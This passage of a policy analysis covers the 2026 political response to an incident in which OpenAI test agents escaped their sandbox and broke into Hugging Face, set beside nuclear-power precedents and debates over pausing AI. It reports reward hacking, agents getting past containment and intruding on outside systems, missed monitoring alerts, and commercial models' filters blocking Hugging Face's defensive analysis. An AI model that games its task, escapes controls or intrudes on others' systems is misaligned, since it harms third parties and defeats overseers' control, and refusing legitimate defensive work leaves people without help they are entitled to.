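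Energy prices drove much of this. Europe lost most of its Russian gas in 2022, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. In October 2026 Taiwanese business groups asked for faster restarts after rising prices had added more than NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) to the state power company's gas bill, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026). The Kuomintang also argued that the island's chip factories and AI industry needed the power. Italy's government cites the growth of data centres as well as its climate targets. Changes of government mattered too. In Belgium and Italy, right-wing parties that had always been friendlier to nuclear power were in office, and the accident that had stopped them from arguing for it was more than a decade old.

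Opponents answer that new reactors would arrive too late to help with today's prices, and the evidence so far supports them. At the beginning of December 2026, none of these four places was building a reactor, and Taiwan and Italy had none running. The reversals have produced electricity only where there was still a working reactor to keep running or restart, as at Doel, Tihange and the 15 reactors in Japan.

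## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the political response in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some people who work on AI risk had expected an incident like this to force governments to act. By early December, members of Congress had introduced several bills and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with six companies, but the United States had adopted no binding rule in response. Yet in June, the government had made a company switch off two AI models within hours, though no disaster had occurred.

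AI is less clearly a state-backed technology than nuclear reactors or the Space Shuttle. Private investors pay for most of it, and an American company needs no federal licence to train or release a model. But the US government promotes the industry, and according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), President Donald Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. If the government stopped AI development, it would be abandoning a technology it had encouraged, as Britain did with airships.

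### The breach and how it came out

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents ran inside a "sandbox", a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the internet.

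OpenAI had set the models security exercises, but they went looking for the answers instead. Researchers call this "reward hacking", getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents got past the controls and reached the internet from 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems.

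In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly confirmed case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. They distinguish it from a Chinese state espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work but people directed it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement. It told the public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack, but the company could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

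The damage was small. The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets, several credentials and four private code repositories, and broke into one other company's service. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets its users download. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and nobody was hurt.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline and made some repairs, then restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before agents got out. It now accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal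 safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The Air Ministry had similarly dismissed its inspector's doubts about R101's gasbags.

The breach was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it produced no pictures and no evacuation, and only two companies had much to clean up. The public learned of it only because both companies chose to disclose it. Covino and colleagues think the reporting laws in California, Illinois and New York would probably not have applied, because the incident fell below their thresholds. Even when they apply, these laws require little more than a summary.

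### The response in order

The table lists the main steps of 2026. The only binding one came before the July incident.

| Date | Step | Legal force and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, lifted on 30 June |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, still in committee in late November |
| Early August | US security review of advanced models before release | Voluntary |
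| 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Company decision, now over |
| September | US–China dialogue on AI | Agreement to talk |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses work on its strongest models | Company decision, ended 1 October |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, not passed |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | Voluntary |

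### A kill switch bill that may not cover the breach

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow them down or shut them off, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it ignored an emergency order.

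The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The July breach prompted the bill but might not have counted under it, because the breach began during a test and an unreleased model did much of the damage. A lawyer could argue, however, that the test was over once the agents reached Hugging Face.

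This mismatch suggests that the sponsors had written most of the text before the breach. In Kingdon's terms, they had a proposal ready when the problem arose, though they had designed it for a somewhat different problem. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, also began before the breach, as a draft published in June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new obligations on matters such as audits and incident reports. The bill has lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because of that provision. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month.

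The Kill Switch Act would let an official stop an AI system after an incident, and the FRONTIER Act is mainly about disclosure, so neither bill would end the technology itself.

### OpenAI stops twice

The only known halts to AI development in these months were ones OpenAI imposed on itself. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks while it rewrote its safety rules. In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, the company reported in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

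Two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had still not fully contained its models. After the second pause, it cut off live internet access for its most advanced training. It also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Both pauses were short. OpenAI's second lasted 11 days, whereas NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. OpenAI kept selling its products, and on 29 September, during the second pause, it launched a new personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

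### The September warnings

Congress reacted more strongly to a resignation than it had to the breach. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

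*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed.

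The July breach probably made these warnings easier to believe. News reports mentioned the breach and the warnings together, and by then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. But the warnings were about human extinction, which most voters can grasp more easily than stolen credentials at an unfamiliar company.

The alarm came at a bad time for legislation, because the House had only four working days left before a six-week break for the elections of 3 November. Neither party had a shared plan, and many Democrats already spoke of AI as a task for 2027. In Germany in 2011, the Greens had been the anti-nuclear party for a quarter of a century, so every coming election put pressure on Angela Merkel. No American party was identified with AI safety in this way, and both parties were split over it.

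### A bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went furthest. On 23 September they unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit *superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any AI system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and to any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

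The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and could review models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compared the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

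This bill is the only proposal of 2026 that comes close to a termination, though how much it would end depends on how its definition is read. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that it would criminalise AI systems already in use. If so, it would end a large existing industry. On a narrower reading, it would ban something nobody has yet built and temporarily halt the rest. Banning something before it exists is usually easier, as Switzerland found when it banned new reactors and let the old ones run.

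Current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) nevertheless gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### Trump, Johnson and the race with China

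Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He said companies were free to slow down without the government telling them to. "But we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he added, because the country would lose its edge to China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found doubts among Senate Republicans too. John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, saw no solution ready for a vote.

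Johnson's argument depends on what China would do during an American pause. If Chinese companies kept going, they would gain ground, and a rival government might end up with the most capable systems. If the two governments paused together, or if American export controls kept Chinese companies short of chips, the United States would lose much less. Johnson did not say how large the American lead was or how long a pause would have to last to erase it.

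Officials made a similar argument in 2003 about relying on Russia for spaceflight, and the harm they feared never came. But the United States lost little military power when it stopped launching its own astronauts, and it could lose much more by falling behind in AI. Johnson's objection is therefore stronger than the Shuttle's defenders' argument, and people will probably raise it again after any future incident.

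The breach gave opponents of strict rules another argument. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures, and it shared its experience with the companies concerned.

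### The White House accord

On 15 September Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning the heads of AI companies to the White House. Two weeks later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under Musk's larger company, SpaceX.

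The accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) traces the language on breaking into systems to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

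Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei described the accord as "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already taking responsibility for safety. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump named a task force to oversee AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

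The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

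At least two of the companies may find the first deadline easy to meet. Anthropic said in October that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. These arrangements give outsiders a better view than they had in July, when OpenAI's leaders did not understand what was happening on their network. Both companies can still remove some confidential material from what the assessors publish.

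American reactor owners also responded to Three Mile Island by inspecting one another, but a federal regulator was writing new rules at the same time and could refuse them a licence. Embarrassment is the most obvious penalty for an AI company that misses a deadline under the accord.

### China and Australia

In September, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an agreement that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported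 that no written statement from the talks included it.

The incident channel resembles the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In both cases, countries found it easier to promise a warning than to limit what they were building. But the convention was binding, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft it, whereas AI has no comparable international body.

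In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

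Australia faces some of the risk from activity outside its territory, much as Massachusetts did with the Seabrook reactor. It can regulate what OpenAI sells to Australians and punish a breach of their data, but it cannot tell the company how to run tests in the United States.

### The June export controls

The US government had already shown how quickly it could act. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general release, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system underlying it. The order suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, and did so that day. Its other models stayed available.

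According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security but gave no details in their letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, so without details from the government, the size of the threat is hard to judge.

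The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day, after a stoppage of about two and a half weeks. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

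In Germany's nuclear moratorium of March 2011, ministers also used an existing power within days and explained themselves poorly. RWE challenged its shutdown order in court and won, whereas Anthropic negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult for Anthropic because American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review.

### Putting the five questions

The proposals ready in July were for testing, disclosure and emergency shutdown powers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which thousands of people signed, but no large party had adopted the idea. Sanders and Casar did not publish their bill until nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In Germany, by contrast, parliament had passed a complete nuclear phase-out law nine years before Fukushima.

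The June order showed that the government had the legal power to stop a model quickly. Because that order covered foreign employees, a similar one could probably have disrupted OpenAI's research on unreleased models. No such order appears in published accounts of the response to the July breach. Officials may have thought it pointless once OpenAI had contained its agents. They also seem to have seen the June problem as a risk that foreigners would misuse an American product, and an export control suits that risk better than it suits a model misbehaving inside the company that developed it.

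A lasting halt would need an act of Congress, which can be blocked at many points. The speaker decides what the House votes on, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. Trump boasted in September that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. This was partly true, but he could choose whether to use that power.

Customers could replace two models for a few weeks at little cost by switching to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor. AI development as a whole has no substitute, and stopping it would be expensive. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing for a share sale that might value it at more than $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Shareholders, many of whom vote, would bear much of the loss.

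In the nuclear cases, the owners usually fought closure, and governments came to accept it under pressure. In September 2026, by contrast, the heads of three leading AI companies said that development should slow down, while the president and the speaker opposed making them do so. This is partly because no company wants to slow down alone. Amodei and his rivals may sincerely want a common limit and still race until they get one. They might also resist a particular law despite welcoming a slower pace in general, but none of the three has yet had to choose, because no bill has come close to passing.

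Judging by the timing, the July breach was a weak trigger for the accord. Trump signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach but only three weeks after Coxon resigned, and the invitation to the White House followed the September alarm. The breach and the other incidents did shape what the companies promised. The breach clearly triggered the Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors introduced within 48 hours, though they would probably have introduced something like it anyway.

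Germany's parliament passed its nuclear phase-out 16 weeks after Fukushima, whereas 16 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu was still arguing that Congress could pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because Merkel could restore a law that her own government had weakened. After Three Mile Island, another accident that killed nobody, federal regulators took 17 months to issue emergency planning rules, even though the regulatory agency and licensing system already existed.

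Democrats will take control of the House in January. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking member of their leadership, is drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which Trump could still veto.

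## Whether a larger AI disaster could halt AI development

The July breach at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it is a poor guide to what governments would do after an AI accident that killed hundreds of people. Many people who work on AI risk expect such an accident to halt AI development, which the breach did not do. Others think the public would misunderstand it, or that AI companies would use it to argue for building more AI.

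### The argument over warning shots

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has published an argument that only a crisis will move governments to limit AI. Private companies control the most advanced models, the United States and China are competing for supremacy, and countries such as Britain are counting on AI for economic growth, so none of them wants binding limits. A crisis, such as AI failures that freeze the financial markets, would force governments to decide quickly and make their decisions harder to block. Chatham House cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis as precedents. It doesn't recommend waiting for a crisis, because unprepared governments tend to write bad rules in a hurry.

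Nuclear power and banking both continued after their crises, under new rules. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn one another of accidents, and after 2008 they made banks hold more capital. Countries have also acted without a disaster. Austrian voters rejected a nuclear plant in 1978, and the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. A crisis therefore seems neither necessary for action nor enough to cause a halt. But Austria gave up only one plant, which had not opened, and the US order lasted less than three weeks. No government has stopped an industry as large as AI without a crisis, so Chatham House may still be right that a halt would take one.

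Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event serves as a warning only to people prepared to see it as one. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Elmore thinks a warning works if people already know that such an event would mean AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Her own warning was the release of ChatGPT in 2022. She had followed the debate over whether machines could ever master language, so she left her job in another field to campaign for a pause.

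Elmore's account fits the nuclear cases, where nearly all the countries that gave up reactors had anti-nuclear campaigns before the accident. But people can also learn what an event means after it happens. In message tests in the summer of 2026, most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face breach, yet many were horrified after a short account of it. Preparation might therefore take an hour instead of a decade, if someone explains the event to people before they hear a rival explanation. Her theory is also hard to test, because whenever an event changes nothing, one can conclude that people were unprepared.

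Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to react. Any disaster that serves as a warning will therefore come from a weaker system, and people will draw conclusions about that system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could blame the terrorist and ask for freedom to build better defences. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could argue that a smarter model would have recognised the trick.

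One proposed precedent for an AI disaster is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts already worried about laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, which killed millions, and only a small number of researchers did the riskiest work. In August 2025, that work still continued almost unrestricted around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

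The best reply comes from an example that Yudkowsky and Soares give. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. Politicians could similarly use an accident with a weak AI system to ban superintelligence, whether or not the accident proved that superintelligence was dangerous. They would need a plan and allies in office. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have since proposed a bill that could serve as the plan, but unlike the officials who wanted a war with Iraq, supporters of a ban do not have a president who agrees with them.

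David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that governments need a disaster to act on AI. He argues that politicians could wait for accidents with earlier technologies because the victims would mostly be other people. A single AI accident could kill everyone, including the politicians, and there may be no smaller accident first. Leaders who understood this would take AI as seriously as a possible war. Krueger compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off. He adds that concern about AI has spread very fast since the start of 2026, and that job losses could also turn voters against it. The events of September support his view, since one researcher's resignation alarmed Congress more than the breach had.

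The strongest objection also comes from the history of nuclear weapons. American leaders understood what an atomic bomb could do but built one anyway, largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both called for disarmament while continuing to build bombs. A leader may fear a dangerous technology but fear a rival having it even more. Donald Trump and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, reason this way about China. Krueger's case also depends on leaders believing the warnings, which Trump called a hoax.

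In a September essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### When disasters lead to treaties

A country could stop AI development more easily if its rivals stopped too, so it matters when disasters produce international agreements. The Option Space, the newsletter that compared several disasters, found that agreement was more likely when five conditions already held:

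- An institution existed that could bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- Investigators could show clearly what had caused the harm.
- The harm crossed borders.
- Governments' political interests pointed the same way.
- A technical or legal solution was ready to use.

| Event | Conditions in place | Conditions missing or weak | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Institution, clear cause | Harm abroad, shared interest, a problem that needed a treaty | None |
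| Ozone hole, 1985 | Institution, worldwide harm, shared interest, substitutes | Clear cause | Binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | All five | None | Two binding conventions within five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Institution, worldwide harm | Agreed origin, shared interest | Treaty in 2025, without enforcement or the United States |

The ozone treaty is the most useful precedent for a halt, because it ended a group of products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted controls for about ten years. By the time scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had a forum for negotiation and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell at a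 profit. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

The ozone case also suggests that clear attribution, one of the five conditions, may help without being essential. Scientists firmly tied the Antarctic hole to CFCs only at about the time governments signed the treaty. A profitable substitute looks more important, and there is none for AI.

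The Option Space offers its five conditions as a rough guide. Four well-known cases cannot show which condition matters most, particularly when Chernobyl met all five. The conditions were also drawn from these cases, so they would be expected to fit them. The Option Space counts any agreement as a success, although the Chernobyl conventions did not shut down any reactors.

Even so, the gaps on the list are real. AI still has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the two leading countries see each other as competitors. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, nevertheless describes a bill that would direct the United States to seek international agreements preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world.

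### What Americans tell pollsters

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reported that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023. The increase was largest among people aged 18 to 29, from 36 to 47 per cent. Nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

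In September the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 per cent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Much of the gap between the two polls probably arises because Gallup let people choose "equal amounts", and 52 per cent did. Quinnipiac's figure had hardly changed since March, despite the Hugging Face breach and the September warnings. A question about daily life may miss a growing fear of catastrophe, and 73 per cent of the people Quinnipiac polled were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

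Poll results on whether to stop AI depend heavily on the alternatives offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey from 10 and 11 June, before the breach, that asked people to choose between pairs of policies. The policies included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and mandatory standards that included safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control. In September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and the left-wing news site Common Dreams reported the results. Data for Progress released them on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, so it had probably finished most of its interviews before the alarm began.

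| Poll (2026) | Sample | Choice offered | For a halt | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
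| Quinnipiac, September | US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30%, until safety can be evaluated | 47%, slow down |

Between a fifth and a third of Americans choose to halt AI development when pollsters also offer a milder way to control it, but about two-thirds do when the only alternative is to do nothing. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The 68 per cent in the Data for Progress poll is still impressive, since it includes 63 per cent of Republicans. But Common Dreams paraphrased the question instead of quoting it, and people asked only whether they support or oppose a bill have no alternative to compare it with.

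The AI Policy Institute's survey has two further weaknesses. Its respondents had signed up to take online surveys, and they may differ from other voters even after weighting. Its most striking result, that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. The margin is so wide that a majority would probably remain with better wording. Congress had a bill for an off switch a month later, but it still has not passed one.

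Message tests suggest that an actual incident can make arguments about AI risk more persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script on AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but conservatives hardly at all. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping and breaking into Hugging Face. They judged that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made catastrophes that had sounded like guesswork seem possible.

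The discussions were small and had no comparison group, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script. For example, they dropped an argument that AI makes people stupid and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, so part of the effect may come from a better script. Participants in the first round also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Those regulations included government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, but not a halt to AI development. The breach made people more afraid, but the tests did not measure whether it made them want to stop AI.

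### Why opinion has not become opposition

In October the Associated Press reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that few people thought either party would handle AI better. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is the reason Trump gives for refusing to slow down.

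Politicians can ignore voters who sincerely want a pause on AI if those voters choose between candidates on other grounds, such as the price of food. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and a polling firm, in which respondents worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

In August possible candidates for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination avoided endorsing Sanders's call for a pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). They were more willing to discuss data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology, but pointed to a bill Ocasio-Cortez was leading for a moratorium on building data centres. Representative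 Ro Khanna supported pausing construction in parts of three states.

People can organise more easily against a data centre than against a model. A data centre needs land, electricity and permits, so its opponents have hearings to attend and local officials to vote out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, 12 points more than before. It also describes protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits in New York and Texas. In Michigan, William Lawrence, a climate activist who campaigned partly on fears about data centres, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat.

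Local opposition to data centres is the closest parallel in AI to the movement that stopped the Shoreham reactor, whose opponents also went door to door and ran candidates for local office. But Suffolk County could keep Shoreham shut because LILCO could not move it. An AI company that loses a permit in Michigan can build in another state or abroad, and meanwhile train models in the data centres it already has. Local refusals would slow AI development and make it more expensive. The opposition may also be easy to satisfy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included safety rules and protection for workers.

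AI's critics have broad public support but little organisation, whereas Germany before Fukushima had a well-organised anti-nuclear movement but divided voters. A deadly AI accident could persuade people who already favour limits to vote on that issue, but it would not create a party for them to vote for.

### A deadly blackout

Suppose that one January an AI agent escapes from a company's test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It breaks into the control systems of several electricity companies in the American Midwest, and the power fails for four days in freezing weather, killing 400 people. Parts of this have already happened. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In February 2021 a winter storm caused a blackout in Texas, and 246 people died by the state's count.

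Investigators would have to find the cause before a rival explanation took hold. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the Spanish government took seven weeks to publish its findings. The AI company's records might identify the agent much sooner, if somebody checked them and the company told the public. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. If the agent had used a freely downloadable model on rented computers, whoever ran it might never come forward.

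Proposals for a response are more developed than they were before July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a system shut down, although its sponsors would have to remove the exclusion for incidents during testing. After 400 deaths, Congress would probably pass a version of it within months. Some members would also call immediately for the Sanders–Casar bill, but that bill would need far more votes than it has ever had.

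The president could move faster. An export control order like the one against Anthropic in June would disrupt research within days if it were extended to unreleased models at every leading company. But it would stretch the purpose of export controls, and Trump would have to want such an order. It would be easier for him to blame one company and stop only that company's work. Every other AI developer would argue, as Sir John Simon did after the R101 crash, that one disaster did not disprove the case for the technology.

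The need for a replacement is a smaller obstacle to halting AI development than it was to ending nuclear power. If the government stopped companies from training new models, customers could keep using existing ones, so nobody would immediately lose a service. Switzerland was able to ban new reactors for much the same reason. The losses would fall on investors, data centre builders and everyone who would have benefited from better models. Switching off the models already in use would be much harder, and the electricity companies would want AI tools to search for other weaknesses in their systems.

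Competition with China would be the main argument against a long halt. A blackout in Ohio would do no harm in Beijing, and Chinese developers would carry on unless their government feared the same accident at home. The US government could use the AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to in September to propose a joint pause. But neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, so each would have to trust the other's word that it had paused. The conservative men in the Engagious groups worried about this, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

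The length of a pause would depend on what companies had to show before restarting. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, engineers found its probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and NASA changed the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot do this, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a faulty part. Developers instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. A pause could last for years if the law required the company to explain why its agent attacked the grid, but only weeks if the company just had to show in tests that the agent no longer did so.

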